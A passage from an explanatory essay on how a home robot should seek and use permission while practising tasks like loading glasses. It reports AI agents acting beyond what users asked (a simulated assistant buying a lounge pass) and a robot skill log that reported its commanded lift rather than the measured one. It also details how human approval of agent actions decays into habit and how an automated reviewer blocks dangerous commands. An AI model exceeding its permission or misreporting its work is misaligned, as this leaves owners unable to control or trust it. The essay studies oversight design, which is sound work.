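Participants in all three groups completed about the same number of tasks, counting both their own and the robot's. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people protected their own work by ignoring the robot when they were busy. They also cite earlier research in which badly timed interruptions on a computer screen reduced performance, perhaps because a message can cover the work, whereas a half-built structure stays in view. A question on the owner's phone might therefore disrupt her email more than a spoken question would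 disrupt her cooking.

Better timing did get the robot help sooner. When it asked during a build, the median participant took 48 seconds to start helping if the timing was random and 12 seconds if a person had chosen the moment. The advantage of having a model choose was less certain, and almost a third of the model's interruptions still came in the middle of a build. Even so, people rated the robot as more considerate when the model chose the moment than when the timing was random.

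The study's robot asked people to build something, so its numbers don't apply directly to a yes-or-no question. But a home robot would also have to wait for a good moment to ask. Nearly three minutes is too long to hold a glass over the rack, so the robot should ask before it picks the glass up.

There may also be no moment that suits everyone. Two people with the same instructions took turns deciding when the robot should approach. One never interrupted a build, while the other sometimes sent the robot in just as a participant was finishing.

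To time its questions well, a robot also has to watch people. *Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a father who worked from home with sensitive client information and put the family's robot into privacy mode during the day. In that mode, the robot would have less information about when to interrupt him while he was working, when an interruption would disrupt him most.

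### How many questions people will put up with

People may like a robot that constantly asks questions if they have set out to teach it. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a humanoid called Simon to recognise arrangements of coloured paper shapes, such as a "house", which was a pink triangle above a square of any colour.

Each person taught Simon under four conditions: it asked no questions, asked one every turn, asked only in certain circumstances, or asked only when the teacher invited a question. Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples when it could ask. People preferred all three kinds of questioning to none, and they found Simon more intelligent and easier to teach when it asked.

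However, these people had come to the laboratory to teach a robot, unlike a parent making dinner. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) notes that people lose control over teaching when the robot leads with questions, which can leave them frustrated and disengaged. Letting the owner invite the questions would return that control, but a robot that needs permission at the time would then have to leave every new glass alone until someone invited it to ask.

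People also remember over weeks how often a robot has bothered them. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, studied this for CoBot, an office robot without arms that needs people to press lift buttons. In earlier work, office workers had been willing to leave their desks to move chairs out of a robot's way. In Rosenthal and Veloso's online survey of 50 people, willingness to help depended on whether the person was in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked, and how often it had asked that week.

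Unnecessary requests reduced people's willingness further. In the survey, people imagined walking to the lift with the robot. If they found nobody else there, 69% said they would be willing to help again within eight hours, compared with only 47% if they found someone who could have helped instead. People may be more or less patient with a real robot. But an owner who looks up from her work to approve a plastic cup might well feel that the robot has wasted her time, and be slower to answer when it asks about the crystal.

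Permission requests would also compete with other calls for help. In the study by Xu and colleagues, robots in four of the eight homes lost operating time because they failed to dock with their chargers. Families often did not notice until much later, so the researchers recommend that robots ask for help when they get stuck. That seems sensible, but a family willing to answer three questions an evening may then answer only one or two about glasses.

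### Questions that are hard to answer

A robot could choose those few questions by how much each would teach it, but the most informative questions can be hard for people to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes this problem for robots that learn preferences by having people choose between two movements. A robot that considers only its own uncertainty may offer a choice that the person can't make confidently, so the proposed method also considers how well the person can answer.

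A robot may be unsure whether to grip a glass's stem with four newtons of force or five. The answer might be very useful, but few owners would know it. They could easily say whether the glass is crystal or whether it normally goes in the dishwasher. If the robot asks only "May I load this glass?", the question sounds easy, and the owner may say yes without realising that she has also approved the grip.

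*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) points out that questions also show the person answering what a robot has and hasn't learned, and that the ones most informative to the robot can give a false impression. If a robot asks only about stemmed glasses, for instance, the owner might assume that it has mastered tumblers. The paper proposes choosing questions partly for what they show the person about the robot's progress, and in an online survey, such questions did convey that progress.

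People also need to know how the robot understood their answer. One participant in the EgoAsk study complained that the robot's "Okay, I've remembered it" didn't indicate what it had remembered. If a robot takes "yes, that's fine" as permission for every glass on the shelf, it should say so before acting.

### Approval by habit

The most detailed numbers on people who approve without reading come from programming. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that asks the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports a rate of 97%.

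A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve a yes. Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *q* the share of bad requests that the person refuses, and *f* the share of good requests that they refuse by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − b × q − (1 − b) × f

Suppose 3% of a robot's requests are bad. An owner who refuses exactly those requests approves 97% and stops every bad attempt. An owner who refuses 3% of requests at random, without looking at them, also approves 97%, but lets through 97% of the bad ones.

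The approval rate also depends on what the robot asks about. If it asks before every tumbler, a careful owner should say yes nearly every time. If it asks only about its riskiest attempts, 97% approval would be more worrying.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, or they may be rejecting safe plans because they would prefer a different approach.

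Measuring *q* directly requires planting requests that are known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

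Auto mode, an automatic check in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it missed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic designed the study and used the results to support making its own product the default, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas an owner might check more carefully before letting a robot handle her grandmother's crystal. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers got that far, since those who approve without reading get through more requests. A family answering three questions an evening would take 17 days to reach 50, which may be less tiring than answering 50 in one session.

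If the numbers did carry over, live permission would be worth much less than it seems. In the earlier example with the $200 heirloom, asking was worth $5.50 because the owner was assumed to catch 80% of bad attempts. If the owner caught only 13.6%, asking would lose the family $1.14 on average, so the robot should leave the glass alone. If the owner caught 5%, a question would prevent 50 cents of expected harm and cost 50 cents, so asking would be no better than trying without asking.

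Frequent questions can also lead people to give up on answering them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some commands without asking. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A tired robot owner might similarly tap "always allow glasses". That would replace live permission with very broad advance permission, given to stop the questions rather than after thinking about what could break.

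### Who may say yes

Even a careful answer is no use if the person giving it has no right to. A study by Xu and colleagues shows how a robot could get this wrong. The researchers designed reminders with ten families, then left a robot with eight of them for about four days. The robot, a Temi, has wheels and a screen but no arms. It took photographs to work out who was in the room and what they were doing, then gave reminders such as to brush teeth or start homework.

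In one home, the robot mistook the daughter for her mother and gave her the mother's reminder. Families mostly took such mistakes lightly, and a misdirected reminder does little harm. But if the robot had been asking for permission, it could have treated the daughter's yes as her mother's. One incident can't establish an error rate, but even a robot that misidentified the person only once in 50 times would, at three questions an evening, credit the wrong person with about 22 answers a year.

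The robot needs to be more certain who is answering when the answer is yes than when it is no. A household could let anyone refuse an attempt, including children and guests, but accept a yes only from particular adults. If the robot mistook a daughter's no for her mother's, the only loss would be some practice.

Before accepting a yes, the robot could require the adult to unlock a phone with a fingerprint. This is better evidence of identity than a face seen across the kitchen, but the adult may be at work with only a photograph to judge from, while the daughter can see that the glass is cracked. For something like the crystal, the robot could ask both of them, though that would interrupt two people instead of one.

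The right adult to ask also depends on the object. A mother may be able to approve practice with the family's tumblers but not with her teenage son's favourite mug or a guest's water bottle. A robot that has already asked who owns each object, as EgoAsk does, would know whom to ask and could avoid interrupting someone who can't give permission.

The robot also can't rely on a child to fetch a parent. One parent in the study said her son told the robot to shut up when it reminded him about bedtime. A boy in another family said the reminders didn't motivate him much because the robot couldn't punish him unless it told his parents. Xu and colleagues suggest involving parents to make reminders more effective, but warn that this could change family roles and raise privacy questions within the household. A robot that told parents each time a child tried to give it permission could have the same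 effects.

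## Combining advance permission, unattended practice and live questions

A family can set different rules for different glasses. It can let the robot practise with tumblers overnight, go through the robot's questions about unfamiliar glasses in one sitting after dinner, and require a live question before the robot touches anything valuable. In the morning, the family can check a log and photographs, then widen the permission or withdraw it. The robot can also make many of its early mistakes in simulation, before it handles a real glass.

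### Limits written in advance

An advance permission has to be specific enough for software to check. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, writes a permission as six entries:

C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

H is the person who consents, A the permitted actions, S the places, T the start and end times, E the exclusions, and P whether the robot may pass the permission on to another robot (no by default). For the tumblers, the mother might permit the robot to load tumblers into the top rack in the kitchen, from midnight to six until the end of the month, excluding crystal and without passing the permission on. The list has no entry for force, so a household would need to add one.

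The limit on objects still depends on the robot recognising a tumbler, and a force cap low enough to protect a thin stem may be too low to hold a wet tumbler.

Vague permissions cause trouble even when the robot recognises everything correctly. In one of Haklidir's invented scenarios, a resident tells a robot to "keep the house tidy". That robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which arranges for a third to dispose of expired items, although the resident never mentioned throwing anything away.

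In simulation, current models follow specific household rules fairly well. LUDIUS, a test of social judgement by Kim and colleagues, includes 100 episodes about one family's customs, and the best two models passed 87% of them. The researchers then reversed some of the rules, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Models still passed 56 of 57 cases that they had passed under the original rules, so they seem to have followed the written rules rather than their own assumptions.

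Even if robots can follow such rules, people may be reluctant to write them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated software assistant through a day of 18 actions. One group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10.

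That was a sensible choice for categories as broad as "delete something", but it left most of the decisions for later. This group took an average of 129 seconds, including the time spent choosing rules, while people who approved every action took 142. The difference could be due to chance. A family might be more willing to decide in advance about something as narrow as "tumblers, top rack, tonight".

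Software can also put an action in the wrong category. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted software tools by what they could do, and it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending the model's low-confidence cases to a person only reduced the miss rate to 11%, because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

### Questions that can wait, and questions that can't

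When a glass falls outside the permission but doesn't need an immediate answer, the robot can photograph it and add it to a list for the evening. At the earlier estimate of 90 seconds each, ten separate questions would take the owner 15 minutes. Answering all ten in one sitting would take about four and a half minutes, because the owner would pick up the phone and get back to work only once.

Some people would also find this more pleasant. One participant in the study by Hu and colleagues preferred to answer "afterwards, in a comfortable place", even though it took some effort to remember the objects. Another wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. A third suggested that the robot ask on the spot only about objects that people keep in varying places, which would leave most questions for later.

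The owner's approval of an item on the list should be narrow, because the scene can change before the robot acts. For example, the owner might approve the third glass from the left at eight o'clock, and someone might put a crystal glass in its place at eleven. The approval should therefore apply only to the glass in the photograph, expire by breakfast, and lapse if the robot can't find a match. This still fails if the two glasses look alike to the robot's cameras. A long list can also lead the owner to approve items out of habit, so the robot should ask the questions with the most at stake first, while the owner is still paying attention.

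Attempts that are hard to undo should get a live question. Haklidir proposes a score for deciding when an existing permission is no longer enough:

Γ = α × irreversibility + β × age of the permission + γ × number of handovers between robots + λ × vagueness

Each quantity is scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. In the worked example, the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the robot must ask again if Γ exceeds 0.45. Even a completely irreversible action adds only 0.4, so a recent and precise permission could keep the total below the threshold. Haklidir therefore adds a rule that irreversible actions need new consent, whatever the score.

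That rule works only if the robot judges irreversibility by what could go wrong. Haklidir lists moving a cup as fully reversible, which is true if the move succeeds. But a robot still learning to move cups may well drop one, and if it breaks an heirloom, the damage can't be undone. The framework is also only a proposal, illustrated with invented scenarios, so nobody yet knows how well its scores would match what people want.

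At night, the robot should leave any attempt that needs a live question until morning and practise only the ones it can easily reverse.

### Practising in a simulated copy

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated practice world from one successful demonstration on a real robot. A camera records colour and depth, and software models the table and objects in a physics simulator. The final arrangement in the demonstration defines success, and a person confirms that definition once per task.

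Before practice starts, the software replays the recorded arm movements in the simulator. If the simulated gripper misses an apple that the real one picked up, something in the simulation is probably the wrong size or in the wrong place. The software also compares the outlines of the simulated objects with those in the camera images.

An AI coding agent then writes a program to control the robot, runs it on varied layouts, finds the earliest step that went wrong, and revises the code. A revision replaces the old program only if it succeeds more often on a separate set of layouts. Each task took two to eight rounds and 100 to 320 simulated attempts. Across eight tasks, including stacking cups, opening a drawer and sweeping, programs written without practice succeeded on an average of 27% of new layouts, compared with 97% after practice.

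The researchers then ran the finished programs on four real robots, which succeeded in 223 of 280 trials, or 80%. The three robots with fixed bases succeeded in 210 of 240. The fourth, a Unitree G1 humanoid, succeeded in only 13 of 40, because its control software shifted its body whenever its arms moved and the simulation didn't model this movement. This omission is serious for home use because many of the home robots companies are developing are humanoids.

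Sun and colleagues also recreated real trials in simulation to see whether the outcomes matched. On the robot used for the demonstrations, they matched in 95% of 80 trials. But that robot succeeded in 91% of its trials, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. The 90% match on a second robot, ARX LIFT2, is better evidence because that robot failed almost a quarter of its trials.

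Some errors in the simulated world can hide a failure. When the researchers made the simulated table two centimetres too low, an unpractised cup-stacking program happened to let go at the right height and succeeded 98% of the time, so the coding agent found almost nothing to fix during practice. With the table at the correct height, the resulting programs succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time, compared with 96% for programs practised at that height. A robot practising with a badly measured dishwasher rack could similarly learn to let go of glasses too high.

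The replay and outline checks flagged every lowered table and 13 of the 16 geometry errors that made a skill fail. The checks can't detect a wrong weight or a surface that is too slippery, so the researchers varied weight and friction during practice. This raised success with a mug three times its expected weight from 10% to 100%, but didn't help at all with a drawer three times too heavy.

RESET also can't yet handle cloth, and it treats objects as rigid. A simulated glass wouldn't crack if the robot squeezed it too hard, so the robot could learn a grip that works in simulation but breaks the real glass. Someone also has to provide the first demonstration, although driving the robot through one placement is less work than approving hundreds of attempts.

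*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) needs no demonstration from the home because it doesn't copy a particular scene. An AI agent studies videos and descriptions in an existing collection of robot tasks and builds related tasks in simulation. For example, it turned a task about organising sunglasses into one in which the robot only had to close a case with the sunglasses already inside.

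The system practised 22 tasks over 15 rounds, and its success rate on new starting positions rose from 28.6% after the first round to 95%. Other AI agents analysed the failures and revised a shared library of skills. The system kept a revision only if average success rose and no task lost more than one of its five test attempts. This limits how much improving one skill can harm other tasks.

Wang and colleagues then froze the skills and tested them on a real two-armed robot. The robot succeeded in all ten trials of each of three tasks: putting a ball in a drawer and closing it, folding a towel, and passing a bowl from one hand to the other. GPT-6 Astra Pro, controlling the same robot through a system without this practice, succeeded in 14 of the 30 trials.

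Even with a perfect score in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. The robot was also allowed to try again within 20 minutes, but trying again can't undo damage such as a broken glass. Towel folding succeeded in only 3 of 10 simulated tests, but the physical test defined success differently, so the two results are hard to compare.

A manufacturer could use the practice tasks of Wang and colleagues before delivery, and a household could then use RESET for its own rack and glasses. With both methods, the skills stay fixed after practice, so permission given the night before would still cover the same skills in the morning. But both teams tested their robots on tabletop tasks in controlled settings. Figure reported 56% success in its own test in unfamiliar homes, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) concludes that home robots still depend on remote operators for much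 of the remaining work.

### Acting first and accepting correction

If an action is easy to undo, the robot could take it without asking and let people correct it afterwards. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) tested this with a robot that learns a household's routines and moves objects to where people will probably need them. If the robot puts a cereal bowl on the counter before breakfast, the resident can leave it there, put it back, or move it to the table.

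All of this happened in simulation. The residents' daily routines came from an existing dataset of three simulated households, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, generated their reactions to the robot. The researchers acknowledge that studies with real people are needed to confirm the results.

The GAP method reduced the number of actions residents had to take by 17.7%, after subtracting the actions they took to undo the robot's work. It also disrupted another 11.7% of their actions, for example by making them fetch an object from an unexpected place. On those figures, the robot saves effort overall only if a disruption takes less effort than about one and a half ordinary actions. Spending five minutes looking for a bowl would probably take a resident more effort than the robot saved by getting it out of the cupboard.

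Acting first can also go badly wrong, as it did with STREAK, an older method that added about 1.6 actions for every one the residents would have taken without a robot. STREAK had done well in earlier tests against fixed recordings of people's behaviour, but people in a recording can't react to a robot's mistakes. In the live simulation, each bad placement changed the scene and led to more bad placements. The researchers tried to prevent this by training only on the residents' own actions and the robot actions they accepted. With a simpler simulated resident, this instead cut the saving by 14.3 percentage points and raised disruptions by 19.1 points, so a home robot should keep its rejected attempts in its records.

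GAP was more stable, partly because it learned from corrections. It estimates how often people accept each object in each place and briefly avoids repeating a placement that someone has just rejected.

None of the simulated mistakes broke anything, and Patel and Chernova gave every ordinary action the same penalty. Their results therefore support acting before asking when the object is a cereal bowl on a counter, but provide no evidence about fragile objects such as glasses. Correction also comes too late to stop the robot from repeating a mistake overnight. If it starts putting mugs on the wrong shelf at midnight, the owner may find all of them there at breakfast.

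### Keeping records and changing the permission

The family needs a reliable record of what the robot did overnight before it can decide what to permit next. For software agents that act in people's accounts, *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends a log of what the agent did, when, under which authorisation, and whether any action needed further confirmation. The same kind of log would let the family see that the robot handled the third glass at 2:14 a.m. under the permission to handle tumblers.

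A log can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Wang and colleagues found that one of their lifting skills moved objects only 4.6 to 5.1 centimetres instead of the intended 6, but reported 6 because it copied the command instead of measuring the result. Photographs taken before and after each attempt provide a separate check, but only if somebody looks at them.

If the results are good, the family can widen the permission, perhaps from tumblers to cheap stemmed glasses. Suppose they require 60 attempts in a row without a breakage. A robot that breaks one glass in 20 has only about a 5% chance of getting through its first 60 attempts without breaking one. But if the count restarts after each breakage, the same robot will reach 60 in a row after an average of about 414 attempts. At 120 attempts a night, that takes about three and a half nights, and the robot breaks about 20 glasses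 along the way. The family should therefore look at the whole record since the last policy update, not just the latest run of successes.

Whether the family withdraws permission should depend on what went wrong. A robot that breaks one tumbler in a hundred will break one on most nights, so withdrawing permission after every breakage would end practice almost at once. But a robot that touches the crystal has gone outside its permission, even if the glass survives, and the family should stop all practice with glasses until they know why.

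Developers have paid little attention to withdrawing permission. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents that keep information between tasks, finds that only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority. It describes many ways to grant and check a permission but almost none to withdraw it, let it expire, or confirm that it was still valid when the agent acted. A permission given for one purpose can also gradually extend to another.

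An expiry date on permissions protects a family that forgets what it has allowed. Withdrawing permission also has to stop work already in progress, as *Delegation Rights* recommends for software. A robot holding a glass should put it down before stopping, because cutting the power might make the robot drop it.

### One week, four results

An invented week shows how much harm the mixed arrangement might prevent. The robot makes 30 attempts that are easy to undo, each with a 1% chance of doing $10 of harm, and 10 that are hard to undo, each with a 5% chance of doing $200. With no questions, the expected harm is

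30 × 0.01 × $10 + 10 × 0.05 × $200 = $3 + $100 = $103

The table compares this with asking about every attempt and with asking only about the 10 that are hard to undo. The catch rate is the share of bad attempts that the owner refuses.

| Arrangement | Questions | Catch rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended, no questions | 0 | None | $103.00 |
| Ask every time, careful answers | 40 | 80% | $20.60 |
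| Ask only about attempts that are hard to undo | 10 | 80% | $23.00 |
| Ask every time, tired answers | 40 | 40% | $61.80 |

If the owner stays careful, the 30 extra questions prevent only $2.40 of harm, or 8 cents each. That is less than the 17 cents' worth of time it took to answer a question in the earlier example, not counting the time needed to get back to work. If 40 questions make the owner less careful, asking every time can leave more harm than asking about only 10 attempts. This happens once the catch rate falls by just over two percentage points, to below about 78%.

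The mixed arrangement depends on the robot recognising which attempts are hard to undo. Each hard-to-undo attempt that it mistakes for an easy one goes ahead without a question and adds $8 of expected harm. Four such mistakes bring the total to $55, which is still better than asking a tired owner about everything, but a fifth brings it to $63, which is slightly worse. A robot that recognises only half of the family's valuable glasses should therefore ask about every glass, even if the owner answers carelessly.

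The calculation also assumes that people answer more carefully when they get fewer questions, and Yan's results cast some doubt on that. Seven of the simulated assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked about all 18 actions refused 60% of those seven. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and asked people about the other ten, and they refused slightly less, at 54%. People who had set their own rules refused only 33% of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

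Using those rates in the invented week reverses the ranking. Asking every time would leave about $42 of expected harm. Asking only about the 10 hard-to-undo attempts would leave $49 at the 54% rate and $70 at the 33% rate.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers for a home robot. People who felt strongly about an action could choose "never", so the rule-setting group's questions went to those who objected less. But even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked automatically, this group stopped only 40% of the unwanted actions. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, but few owners would want a robot to break an heirloom. The sessions also lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show how people would answer after weeks of questions.

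A manufacturer could measure the catch rate at home by occasionally asking the owner about an attempt that the robot will not carry out, such as loading the crystal. At one test question a week, collecting 20 answers would take almost five months. If the owner refused 16 of the 20, the true catch rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.
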